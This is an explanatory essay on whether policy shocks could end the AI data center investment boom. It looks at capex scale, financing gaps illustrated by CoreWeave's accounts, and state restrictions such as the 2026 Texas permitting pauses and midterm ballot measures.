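# Could political instability and policy shocks end the AI investment boom?

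## The AI investment boom and what would count as its end

The AI investment boom is the surge since 2023 in spending on AI data centers, chips, power supply and AI companies, along with the accompanying rise in share prices. Most of the money comes from a few very large American companies, and most of it goes into buildings, electrical equipment and, above all, computers. This is capital spending, or capex, which means money spent on assets that should last for years. The companies are spending well ahead of the profits they hope for. Whether erratic government policy could end the boom depends on how the boom works and on what would count as its end.

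### Who pays whom

The chain of payments begins with users, such as an office worker who pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot, or a software company that pays a fee for every million tokens (a token is roughly a word) a model produces for it. That money goes to an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces where it goes next. Several developers own no large data centers, so they rent computing power from companies that do, often by the chip-hour and sometimes under contracts that commit them to a minimum spend.

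The biggest companies renting out computing power are the hyperscalers, the few very large companies that build and run most cloud data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet's Google together hold 65% of the world cloud market. Meta builds on a similar scale, mainly for its own apps. Smaller AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

The landlords in turn pay the hardware makers. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea manufacture them, and firms like Dell and Supermicro assemble them into servers. Few companies compete at each of these steps, and their margins are high. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, including $75.2 billion from data centers (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). The chip makers have therefore already made their profits, while the landlords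 must earn theirs over the years they rent out the chips.

Cloud companies also invest in the AI developers that are their customers. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. The money a developer pays its cloud provider may therefore have come from that provider's own investment. This makes it hard to tell how much of the demand for computing comes from paying users, and it means that trouble at one company in the chain would soon reach the others.

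### How large it is

The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that the hyperscalers will spend about $800 billion in 2026, twice the 2025 figure, and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Goldman Sachs reaches a similar estimate for 2026, $765 billion, by taking Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data center revenue and working out the buildings and power that so many chips would need.

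*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, gives the most detailed projection of the boom's future size. Van Nieuwerburgh starts with the cost of one AI campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes use. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. He then estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032 and a further 118 gigawatts later. Spending from 2025 to 2032 would total about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications. The projection holds only if developers build that capacity, but its starting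 point is fairly solid. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they spent in 2020. Their 2026 spending will be the first to exceed the cash their operations bring in.

McKay writes in a Minneapolis Fed article that total private investment in the United States has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing's share has shrunk while AI's has grown. By that measure, the economy as a whole is not having an investment boom like that of the 1990s.

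One widely read figure is simply wrong. CBS News reported a Federal Reserve estimate that AI-related spending accounted for roughly 20% of US GDP over the preceding year. A fifth of US GDP is more than $6 trillion, several times what the hyperscalers spend. The Fed researchers, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, measured something else: how many percentage points AI-related spending added to GDP *growth*. Leaving out a small correction term, their calculation for each category of spending is

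contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of the category

so a category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 25% in a year adds half a percentage point. They add up software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for imports, since a server from Taiwan is American investment but not American production. For the first quarter of 2026 the answer was about 0.73 of a percentage point, in an economy growing at an annual rate of 2.1%, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That is a third of growth. Perhaps CBS News turned a share of growth into a share of GDP; no figure of 20% appears in the text of the Fed note.

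If the hyperscalers spent $800 billion every year from now on, their contribution to growth would drop to about zero, even though none of them had cut spending. Something like this began to happen in 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US investment in information technology grew at annual rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters, so spending kept rising but added less to growth each quarter. Anyone who watched only GDP could conclude that the boom was over while companies were spending more than ever.

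Capex figures can also overstate or understate AI investment. Soto and colleagues point out that Amazon's include warehouses. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers also increasingly lease data centers built by others, and their capex excludes those buildings.

### Three meanings of "end"

People who predict the end of the boom may mean a fall in share prices, a cut in announced plans, or a fall in actual spending that lasts a year or more. Any of these can happen without the others, and they unfold over very different timescales.

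AI-exposed shares sold off in the week of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026). Share prices can move within minutes, but a bad week on the stock market does not force builders to stop work. A deep fall would still hurt the economy. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, treats this as a separate channel, through which shareholders feel poorer and spend less whether or not construction continues.

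Announced plans respond more slowly, and an announcement commits a developer to little. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, by the Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, puts developers' plans for future US data centers at more than $1 trillion in the fall of 2025. The paper forecasts spending from these plans, allowing for the share of projects that developers abandon, the time from plan to groundbreaking, and the time from groundbreaking to completion. Its mean forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was $370 billion at an annual rate. If the flow of new plans doubled from its 2024–2025 pace, investment in 2027 would reach $930 billion; if it fell to a quarter of that pace, investment would be $360 billion. Even in the low case, spending in 2027 would be about the same as the mid-2026 forecast because builders would still be working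 through old projects, so a collapse in new plans would end growth in spending before it caused a decline.

Only a lasting fall in actual spending would count as an end to the boom without qualification. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, US technology investment fell by 18.6% over two years, according to official statistics that Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, cites in The Star's *What if the AI boom reverses?* It fell by 5% after the booms that ended in 1962 and 1969. These figures cover all technology equipment and software, and much of that has little to do with AI. The United States spent $1.5 trillion on this broader category in 2025, so an 18.6% fall would be about $280 billion. If the whole cut fell on AI data centers, the hyperscalers' 2026 budget would shrink by more than a third.

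A fall in technology investment much smaller than the dot-com bust could still do real damage, it seems, though the figures here come only from models by one strategist, Klement. In them, a 5% drop in US technology investment takes up to one percentage point off GDP over the following year. A 6% drop probably brings a recession and a fall of more than 20% in US shares, and a repeat of 2000 could more than halve share prices.

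By this standard, the boom had not ended by the fall of 2026. *Our IMEN Updates & Highlights 2026 #45* (IMEN Economics, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, with investment surging. The quarter ended a month before the midterms, so these figures can't show how companies responded to them.

### Shocks, uncertainty and instability

A policy shock is a government decision or election result that surprises investors and changes what an investment will earn. The November midterms are an example if the sell-off reflected what investors thought the new office-holders would do to AI companies.

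Policy uncertainty is doubt about what the rules will be. A cloud company that knows it will pay a 25% tariff on servers next year can budget for it. If the tariff might be zero or 50%, the company may prefer to wait until the rate is settled.

Political instability is a deeper problem, in which rules, office-holders or institutions change so often, or so irregularly, that nobody can rely on a commitment. For example, a county might approve a data center, revoke the permit after an election, restore it under threat of a lawsuit and then revoke it again. A developer there would gain little from knowing the current rule, because it could soon change.

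A shock can even reduce uncertainty. *Markets like when the fog of uncertainty starts to lift* (Peck, 2026), published the morning after the midterms, reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found less uncertainty could mean better returns for investors. But AI shares sold off that same week. Share prices can fall even as uncertainty falls if investors dislike what they learn.

The usual measure of policy uncertainty is Baker, Bloom and Davis's index, published in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States*. The monthly version combines how often newspapers use terms related to economic policy uncertainty, how many federal tax provisions are due to expire, and how much professional forecasters disagree, according to the chart site *Dashboard Charts*. Baker and colleagues put the index at 95 for October 2024, just before the presidential election. It was 267 in March 2026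 and 212 in April. A version that uses only news articles peaked at 537 in April 2025, against a low of 37 in July 2007, according to CEIC's *United States Categorical Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*. Baker and colleagues still had that version at 345 for February 2026.

A daily index, also drawn from newspapers, covers later in 2026. Baker and colleagues put it at 195 on September 4, 710 on September 6 and 264 on September 8. The high readings fell on the Labor Day weekend, when newspapers run fewer articles, so the spike is probably noise. At the start of fall 2026, uncertainty seems to have been below its 2025 peak but well above its level before the 2024 election. Trade policy was still a large part of it in late November, judging by the title of a Federal Reserve note, Qin's *Why Has Global Trade Remained Resilient Despite High Trade Policy Uncertainty?* (2026). The title also indicates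 that trade held up, so a high reading doesn't prove that businesses will stop what they are doing. And because the index covers all economic policy, a dispute over health spending can raise it without affecting data centers.

### The argument in five premises

The case that policy could end the boom runs as follows.

1. **The capital needs early returns.** Investors want payment, or good reasons to renew their funding, before the data centers earn enough to provide it. The time between those two dates is the timing gap.
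2. **Policy can reduce or delay the returns.** A tariff makes servers dearer. A moratorium, a temporary official halt to approving or building data centers, pushes the income further into the future.
3. **Uncertainty then makes firms stop.** Nobody can un-build a data center, so there is value in delaying until the rules are clearer. Economists call this the option to wait.
4. **Investors treat the shock as lasting.** They lower their forecasts for many years ahead, or they raise the discount rate, the yearly return they demand and use to convert future income into a present value. They do not assume that the government will soon back down.
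5. **No rescue comes.** Governments neither reverse the policy nor step in with money, guarantees or orders of their own.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, there would be a 17% chance that all of them were true. But they aren't independent. Investors who think a shock is permanent will also want their money back sooner, so if the fourth premise is true, the first is more likely to be true. The boom could also end without all five being true. For example, a national ban on new data centers would stop construction even if the option to wait played no part.

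How much of the chain has to hold also depends on which "end" is meant. For share prices to fall, it is enough that policy threatens returns and investors believe the threat will last. Announced plans can shrink once companies decide to wait. A lasting fall in actual spending requires much more, because money has to run short or building has to become impossible, and that has to continue for a year or more.

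### Trigger and cause

Even if all of this happened, and spending fell by a fifth in the two years after a drastic policy, it would still be unclear whether the policy caused the bust or only triggered it. The policy would be a cause if the bust would not have happened without it, and a trigger if it only determined the timing of a bust that was coming anyway.

Wang and Chen use a formula from the theory of bubbles, P = F + B, to split an asset's price into two parts. F is the value of the income that investors can reasonably expect, and B is the bubble, the part that rests on hopes of selling to someone else for more. The formula helps distinguish the cause of a fall in price from its trigger. A policy that destroys F is a cause. If B is large, almost any bad news might burst it, and a policy that happens to be that news is a trigger. Wang and Chen see AI as a real technological revolution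 with bubbles in some places, such as thinly profitable app companies and speculative data center projects. One shock could therefore trigger a fall at the app companies and cause a fall at a supplier with solid earnings.

If AI investment falls soon after a policy shock, the timing alone is weak evidence that the policy caused the fall. Klement observes that a drop in technology investment has followed every technology boom since the Second World War. If booms end regardless, and governments do something drastic in most years, the end of a boom will almost always coincide with some drastic policy. The case for blaming the policy would be stronger if returns had been on track before it arrived, if spending held up in places it did not reach, and if builders resumed investing once the government reversed it.

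## Why AI investors need returns before the profits arrive

An AI data center can be a good investment and still ruin the company that built it if the bills come due before the income arrives. The argument that policy could end the boom starts from this timing gap. A permit dispute or moratorium that delays a data center by a year does limited harm if the owner can pay its bills in the meantime, but may otherwise bankrupt the owner.

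### Where the gap comes from

Data centers take time to build, and companies sign up for electricity long before they can use it. According to the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract at the end of September 2026 and just over 1.7 running. During the quarter, it signed for more than 900 megawatts and switched on about 200. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts on CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that most of the cost of a typical five-year contract comes at the start, when the company buys the equipment.

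Customers also take time to benefit from AI. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why a major new technology can seem to make firms less productive at first. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain staff, redesign procedures and rewrite software. Official statistics mostly don't count this work as investment, so the firm appears to be using more labor to produce the same output. Measured productivity dips, then climbs once the changes start to raise output. Wang and Chen point to an older precedent, the electric dynamo, which Paul David compared with computers in 1990. The dynamo's gains came only after organizations had changed to make use of it.

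But customers pay a data center's owner even during the dip. An insurance company that spends two years learning to use AI rents chips from the first day. The owner is at risk if the contract expires before the insurer has seen much benefit, because the insurer may then decide not to renew.

Meanwhile the chips lose value because better ones keep arriving and the heat of constant use may wear out the old ones, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out. Companies record this loss as depreciation, a yearly charge for the aging of their assets. For the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported $1.39 billion in depreciation and amortization (the same charge for intangible assets) on revenue of $2.58 billion. It reported a profit margin of 59% excluding this charge and 5% including it.

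Borrowers must repay debt on fixed dates, even if a county revokes a building permit. CoreWeave owed $35.1 billion on June 30, with about $7.5 billion due within a year.

### What a lost year costs

Suppose a cluster of AI chips and its building cost 100 and earn 30 a year, after running costs, for five years. If investors require a 10% annual return, the first year's 30 is worth 30 ÷ 1.1 = 27.3 today, the second year's is worth 30 ÷ 1.1² = 24.8, and so on. The five payments together are worth 113.7 today, which is 13.7 more than the initial cost.

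Now suppose a permit dispute leaves the finished cluster idle for its first year. The chips age anyway, so the cluster still stops earning at the end of year five. Losing the first year's payment turns the gain into a loss of 13.5. If the discount rate had instead risen to 13% with no delay, the project would still have gained 5.5.

| Case | Value today of the income | Gain or loss on a cost of 100 |
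|---|---|---|
| As planned, 10% discount rate | 113.7 | +13.7 |
| Discount rate of 13% | 105.5 | +5.5 |
| First year idle, chips keep five full years of earning | 103.4 | +3.4 |
| Chips last four years instead of five | 95.1 | −4.9 |
| First year idle, chips age meanwhile | 86.5 | −13.5 |

A year's delay reduces the project's value far more than a three-point rise in the discount rate. The rate would have to reach almost 22% to have the same effect. Most of the loss comes from the chips aging during the delay. If they could be stored for a year without losing value, the project would still make money.

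The harm from a delay also depends heavily on when it comes. In Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown of a 200-megawatt campus, computing equipment makes up about 68% of the cost. If the builder learns of the delay in time to postpone buying the chips, it spends 32 now and 68 a year later, and the project still gains 9.6. A moratorium that stops projects before they order hardware therefore does much less harm to each one than a refused power connection does to a finished building full of chips.

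Some companies are exposed to the worse kind of delay. CoreWeave brought equipment deliveries forward in the third quarter of 2026, which raised its capital spending to $14.5 billion, above the $13.5 billion top of its forecast. But Global Data Center Hub noted that the company did not raise its forecast for the power it would have running at the end of the year, so it was buying chips sooner without expecting to plug in more of them by December.

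### How quickly a data center pays for itself

The example depends on the cluster earning 30 a year. If it earned 35, it would just about break even after a lost first year, and if it earned 100, the delay would be a minor problem.

Carpinelli and colleagues think the true figure is at the high end. They price a modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of land, building, power and cooling. Cloud providers quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent such a rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At those prices, a rack in constant use earns back its cost within a year. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that short chip lives are less worrying than they sound, because the payback is also short and older chips can be used for easier work. If they are right, the first premise of the argument is much weaker.

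CoreWeave's accounts suggest a much slower payback. At its second-quarter pace, the company was earning about $6 billion a year before interest, taxes and depreciation, or about 13% of the $46.7 billion book value of its property and equipment. That understates the return on working equipment, since some of it was not yet in use, but even if half had been idle, the other half would have earned only about 26% a year.

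Much of the difference probably comes from prices. The rack calculation uses list prices for rent, but large customers negotiate, as Carpinelli and colleagues say. CoreWeave also has to pay for leased buildings and staff, which the calculation largely leaves out. For an AI cloud company in mid-2026, 30 a year looks like a much better guess than 100.

The figure may have improved since. CoreWeave's managers said they raised prices by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, and that older generations of chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the spring. If chips earn more as they age, a delayed cluster loses little by standing idle. But these prices reflect a shortage, and Global Data Center Hub expects them to last only until supply catches up, which is also when investors will find out how long a chip stays profitable. A moratorium that delays new data centers prolongs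 the shortage and so raises the income of those already running, which complicates predictions that moratoria will ruin the industry.

### Who can survive the wait

A company gets through the timing gap if

cash on hand + new funding ≥ total cash shortfall until break-even

where the shortfall is everything it must pay out, including equipment and debt repayments, minus what it takes in. A profitable project does not help if the left side runs out first. Delay makes the right side bigger. A frightened market makes the left side smaller, and policy could do both at once.

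CoreWeave shows how much a company can depend on new funding. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.7 billion in cash, while it spent $14.1 billion on equipment and repaid $5.2 billion of debt, leaving it $15.7 billion short. It covered this by borrowing $16.7 billion and selling $3 billion of shares. The gap between its operating cash and equipment spending has widened every quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $5.7 billion to $7.5 billion.

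Much of that spending is voluntary, but CoreWeave would probably have needed lenders even if it had stopped buying chips. At the end of June it had $5.5 billion in unrestricted cash, customers owed it $2.5 billion, and another year of earnings at the second-quarter rate would have brought in $6 billion, for a total of $14 billion. Its obligations came to about $20 billion, made up of $7.5 billion of debt due within the year, $10.1 billion of unpaid bills and accrued costs, and about $2.6 billion of interest. This comparison is rough because new bills normally replace some of the old ones, but the gap of about $6 billion is still large.

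Bond investors became nervous about debt in October, three weeks before the midterm elections. Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains…*, reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart showing the yield on CoreWeave's bonds touching 15%, and that the company's shares fell sharply. Six months earlier, CoreWeave had sold notes due in 2031 that paid 9.75%, according to its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis (2026). For a note like that to yield 15% in October, its price would have to fall to about 83 cents on the dollar. Edwards mentions no government decision as the reason.

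In November Agrawal said that CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields", as reported by Dina (2026) in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Unsecured lenders have no claim on any particular asset if the borrower fails. CoreWeave could still borrow against its customers' contracts, and early talks on a new loan of that type pointed to a rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds were yielding. The new loan would be modelled on an $8.5 billion loan from March, which was secured on computing equipment and a customer contract. The March loan was the first of its kind to get an investment-grade rating, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). Lenders were therefore still willing to fund AI in October, but they wanted a stronger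 claim on the money customers had agreed to pay.

The failure of companies like CoreWeave might not matter much to the boom. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of them to stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenue won't cover their costs. But a new owner can buy a bankrupt company's chips cheaply and keep renting them out. CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026, $37 billion to $39 billion, is also only about a twentieth of what Capital Economics expects the hyperscalers to spend.

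The hyperscalers are much less likely to fail. Global Data Center Hub says Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for their data centers out of operating cash. That is a little out of date, going by Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast that spending will exceed operating cash in 2026. Still, their older businesses bring in money every quarter whatever happens to AI. If a cluster stood idle for a year, they would lose money on the project, but no lender would seize the company over it.

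Shareholders may still have to wait longer than they expect. Carpinelli and colleagues set aside most worries about short chip lives, but accept that a company has to replace its chips to stay in business. Our cluster earns 150 over five years, and replacing it takes 100 of that, assuming that prices hold and the building needs replacing too. That leaves 10 a year to distribute, a third of what the cluster seemed to be earning. If the chips last only four years, it leaves 5 a year. Even a successful AI business may therefore have little cash to distribute while it keeps its data centers up to date, so it depends on investors continuing to believe in it, and policy can affect that belief without bankrupting any company.

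AI developers that rent their computing power avoid the cost of building data centers, but they commit to spending on computing before they know their future revenue. A developer might have revenue of 20 this year, expect 60 next year and sign up for 50 worth of computing power to serve the new customers. If the growth comes a year late, it takes in 20 and owes 50. It must then raise the missing 30, or one and a half years' revenue, from investors who have just watched it miss its forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a developer that has bought too much computing power can go bankrupt if its growth forecast is off by just a year.

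Developers have so far covered the gap largely by selling new shares to investors. Wang and Chen cite AI Index figures that put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. They count the developers' high private valuations among the fragile parts of the boom, partly because of the circular funding between developers and their suppliers. A developer also has less collateral to offer a nervous lender than CoreWeave does, since it may not own a large data center.

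### What the contracts protect against

CoreWeave's defenders reply that the company has already sold its capacity. Evan Schlossman, whose fund Neostellar Capital has owned a stake in CoreWeave since 2024, told Edwards that customers have signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige them to pay whether or not they use the service. At the end of June these contracts totaled $103.7 billion, with 41% due through 2028. By the end of September, CoreWeave's wider measure of contracted future revenue was $132.5 billion, nearly three times its debt of $46.9 billion.

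CoreWeave's customers must pay for chips even if they don't use them, which protects the company well if they lose interest in AI, but much less well against a policy delay. According to a footnote in CoreWeave's results, its backlog is "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements", so customers need not pay for chips that never come online. If a permit or a power connection comes a year late, CoreWeave can lose that year's revenue and still owe that year's interest.

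In September Oracle sent a force majeure notice to Blue Owl, the developer of a huge data center in New Mexico, over worries that the site would miss its planned 2028 opening. Force majeure clauses excuse a party from its obligations when something outside its control gets in the way. Edwards takes the notice as a sign that customers might be able to walk away from their commitments. One notice is weak evidence for that, and sending it doesn't mean Oracle will leave. But it does show a big customer preparing its legal position two years before the planned opening.

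Contracts can also end before the debt is repaid. CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type relied on contracts that lasted until the debt was due. In the third quarter it closed a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter contracts, which CoreWeave said would open up a broader range of business customers and deals with higher margins. But if a contract ends before the loan is repaid, the company has to rent out the same, now older, chips again to keep up its payments. That is easy in a shortage but would be much harder if many new data centers opened in the same year.

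Lately customers have been filling the gap by paying in advance. In the third quarter, CoreWeave took in about $2.1 billion more in advance payments than it used up by delivering services, which exceeded the $2 billion in cash its operations produced in total. It expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including more than $3 billion for equipment that is already running. This money is probably cheaper than CoreWeave's debt, which costs 7.9% a year on average. But CoreWeave has to deliver on schedule to earn it, and its customers now have to wait for the returns instead. Microsoft can easily manage that, but OpenAI, another major customer, has to get the money from its own revenue or investors.

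### Whether revenue is catching up

Optimists can point to fast revenue growth. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $350 billion in the year to the fall of 2025, and Carpinelli and colleagues found that they were growing at well over 20% a year. But most of that revenue probably still came from conventional services such as web hosting, and the companies don't publish a split between those services and AI. Carpinelli and colleagues, writing in January 2026, also found no public accounts for OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both private companies at the time.

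An investment of 100 that lasts five years has to earn 26.4 a year to return 10%. If the hyperscalers spend $800 billion in 2026, that spending has to bring in about $211 billion a year after running costs to earn the same return. Buildings last longer than chips, so the real requirement is lower, perhaps $175 billion. Growth of 25% on $350 billion of cloud revenue adds less than $90 billion, before any costs. The rest would have to come from faster cloud growth than in 2025, or from uses that don't appear in cloud revenue, such as Meta's advertising or Google's own products. Both are plausible, and some of the $800 billion goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. But if the extra revenue comes in 2029 instead of 2027, the delay will use up two of the chips' five years.

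Fast growth can even widen the gap for a time, because every new contract means buying more chips up front. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, argues that the gap will close as the company grows, since each new data center is a smaller addition to a larger base that is already earning. The third-quarter results partly support him. Revenue was up 168% on a year earlier, and the operating margin doubled from the previous quarter to about 10%, though it had been about 16% a year before. Interest has also grown quickly. The company forecast interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion for the last quarter of 2026, while its full-year forecasts imply adjusted operating income of no more than about $850 million for that quarter.

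## Limits on building data centers

A data center can't earn revenue until a utility connects it to the grid, and many projects never reach that stage because a county refuses a permit. In the United States, states, counties and cities make most of these decisions, and in 2026 a growing number of them began refusing projects.

### Ways to stop a project

A developer first needs land zoned for a data center, and a city council can refuse to rezone farmland. The developer then needs building permits and, for a campus with its own gas turbines or large backup generators, an air permit from the state environmental agency. A utility or grid operator has to agree to supply the power, which may require new lines and substations. Many designs also need a lot of cooling water, which the local water district may not be able to supply. A refusal at any of these steps can end a project or delay it for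 years.

Governments can also withdraw tax breaks, which does much less harm. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25% sales tax. The exemption is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion in 2028 and 2029, up from $14.6 million in 2014 and 2015, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). Computing equipment makes up about 68% of a project's cost in Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown, so losing the exemption would raise the total cost by about 4%. The five-year cluster described earlier would still gain about 9.5 on a cost of 100, down from 13.7.

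A moratorium stops good and bad projects alike, and its end date may depend on a future legislature.

The federal government can override only some state and local limits on data centers. A president cannot rezone a county by executive order. Congress could bar states from banning data centers, on the ground that the centers serve interstate commerce. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 similarly let local governments decide where cell towers go but forbade them to block mobile service altogether. Even with such a law, Congress could not order state officials to process the permits, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not force them to run its programs.

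| Tool | Who usually holds it | How far Washington can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Cities and counties | Only through a new act of Congress, except on federal land |
| Air and water pollution permits | State agencies, largely applying federal law | Partly: it sets minimum standards, but states can usually be stricter |
| Grid connection | Utilities, grid operators, state regulators | Partly, through its authority over interstate transmission, but very little on the main Texas grid |
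| Water supply | States, cities, water districts | Hardly at all |
| Tax breaks | States and local governments | Not at all, though it can offer its own |
| Moratorium | Any of the above | Depends on which approval it suspends |

Federal regulators have less say over grid connections in Texas than in any other state because the main Texas grid lies almost wholly within the state. Texas is also where developers plan the most data center construction.

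Congress seems unlikely to tighten or loosen limits on data centers soon, which leaves the decision to the states. Matt Gertken, chief geopolitical strategist at BCA Research, expected President Trump to block any bill that would seriously slow construction, according to Gulf Times' *Investors see risk from US polls as data centre backlash builds* (2026). A bill to force data centers on unwilling states would also have little support. Members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats in the midterms than those who opposed them, according to a Newsweek analysis cited in Mollman's *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout* (2026).

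### The votes of November 3

Voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures involving data centers on the day of the midterms. Mollman reports that they backed a restriction or ban in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

The figures 41 and "nearly 40" probably cover the same votes. The 41 are ballot measures, including the one the industry won, while Capital B's headline counts towns that voted against projects. A town with two measures on its ballot would count twice in the first figure and once in the second.

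Forty towns can't stop much building on their own in a country with more than 3,000 counties. The lopsided result also overstates how unpopular data centers are, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have organized. Polls are a better guide. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that 69% of Democratic registered voters and 43% of Republican ones wanted limits on building data centers, Gulf Times reported. In Texas, the Texas Politics Project put opposition at 56%, according to E&E News' *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar*.

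The Republican figure may matter more than the Democratic one, because if only one party wanted limits, developers could build in states run by the other. With four in ten Republican voters in favor of limits, Republican candidates have started to run against data centers too. In Pennsylvania, the Republican nominee for governor campaigned on halting their development. The Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, once boasted of a $20 billion Amazon project, but in August he signed an order imposing strict new requirements on developers.

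### How Texas went from welcome to moratorium

Texas has more data centers than any state except Virginia. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, counted 335 in operation and at least 248 planned. As late as November 2025, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, wanted the state to become the "epicenter of AI development".

The opposition started in rural Texas counties, which have little power over land use. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Hood County commissioners twice tried and failed to pass a moratorium, as a state lawmaker warned that they were exceeding their authority. Hill County passed a one-year moratorium in May but rescinded it after a lawsuit, according to E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*. Opponents needed help from someone with more authority, and Governor Abbott was up for reelection.

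On June 10, Governor Abbott gave orders to the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and ERCOT, the nonprofit that runs the main Texas grid. The main order was that data centers must pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). In July, the commission's chair replied with a list of what the commission had already done and asked the Legislature for more authority.

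In late July, Abbott's Democratic opponent, the state legislator Gina Hinojosa, called on him to go further and sign an emergency order stopping new data centers until the Legislature met. "He has the power to do it today," she said in her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

Less than two weeks later, on August 3, Abbott used much of that power when he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and said that none could move forward until it was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*). Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and plans to limit the nuisance to neighbors. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) pointed out that the order made no exception for small projects or for those unrelated to AI. ERCOT postponed its "Batch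 Zero" study, which was meant to assess large power requests together instead of one by one. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental commission to issue no permits for data centers until ERCOT and the state water board had both finished their audits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). This largely prevents developers from avoiding the queue by generating their own power, because a gas turbine needs an air permit from the commission.

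These orders blocked new approvals but did not stop all work. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) includes an aerial photograph of the huge Stargate campus in Abilene under construction on August 26, three weeks after the first pause. Hinojosa objected that a governor's guidelines "aren't laws". In a 2026 campaign statement on companies that had praised Abbott's plan, she asked what would happen on November 4, the day after the election.

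Texas Governor-elect Hinojosa had promised an "immediate moratorium" until the Legislature passed protections for Texans. Bickerton lists among her conditions that data center companies hire union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements. A week after the election, EconoTimes' *Texas Gov.-Elect Hinojosa Seeks Pause on New Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that she wanted to suspend construction, but her campaign had called for a pause on approvals. The difference matters to investors because a pause on construction could leave buildings unfinished when their chips are already on order.

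### What a governor can do alone

Abbott's pauses show that a Texas governor can stop approvals by letter, at least while the agencies comply. The agencies have reason to comply because the governor appoints the members of the utility and environmental commissions. But those members serve staggered six-year terms, so Hinojosa will begin with Abbott's appointees, who may well keep enforcing the existing pauses but might resist a tougher one.

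Her other option is an emergency order, which in Texas can have the force of law. Hill County's experience suggests that someone would sue, and the courts would then decide whether a shortage of water or power counts as an emergency. The Republican legislator Brian Harrison wants to limit the governor's emergency powers before she takes office on January 19, according to CadNews' *Hinojosa vows to protect Texas citizens from data centers*. That would require a special session, which only Abbott can call.

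A governor needs the Legislature to repeal a tax exemption, give counties zoning powers or write permanent water rules. Walden (2026) reported in *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* that Democrats won a majority of state leadership positions in November. Rural Republicans may matter as much. Some had already sided with Democrats on moratoria, while Republicans from cities and suburbs worked to restrict local control.

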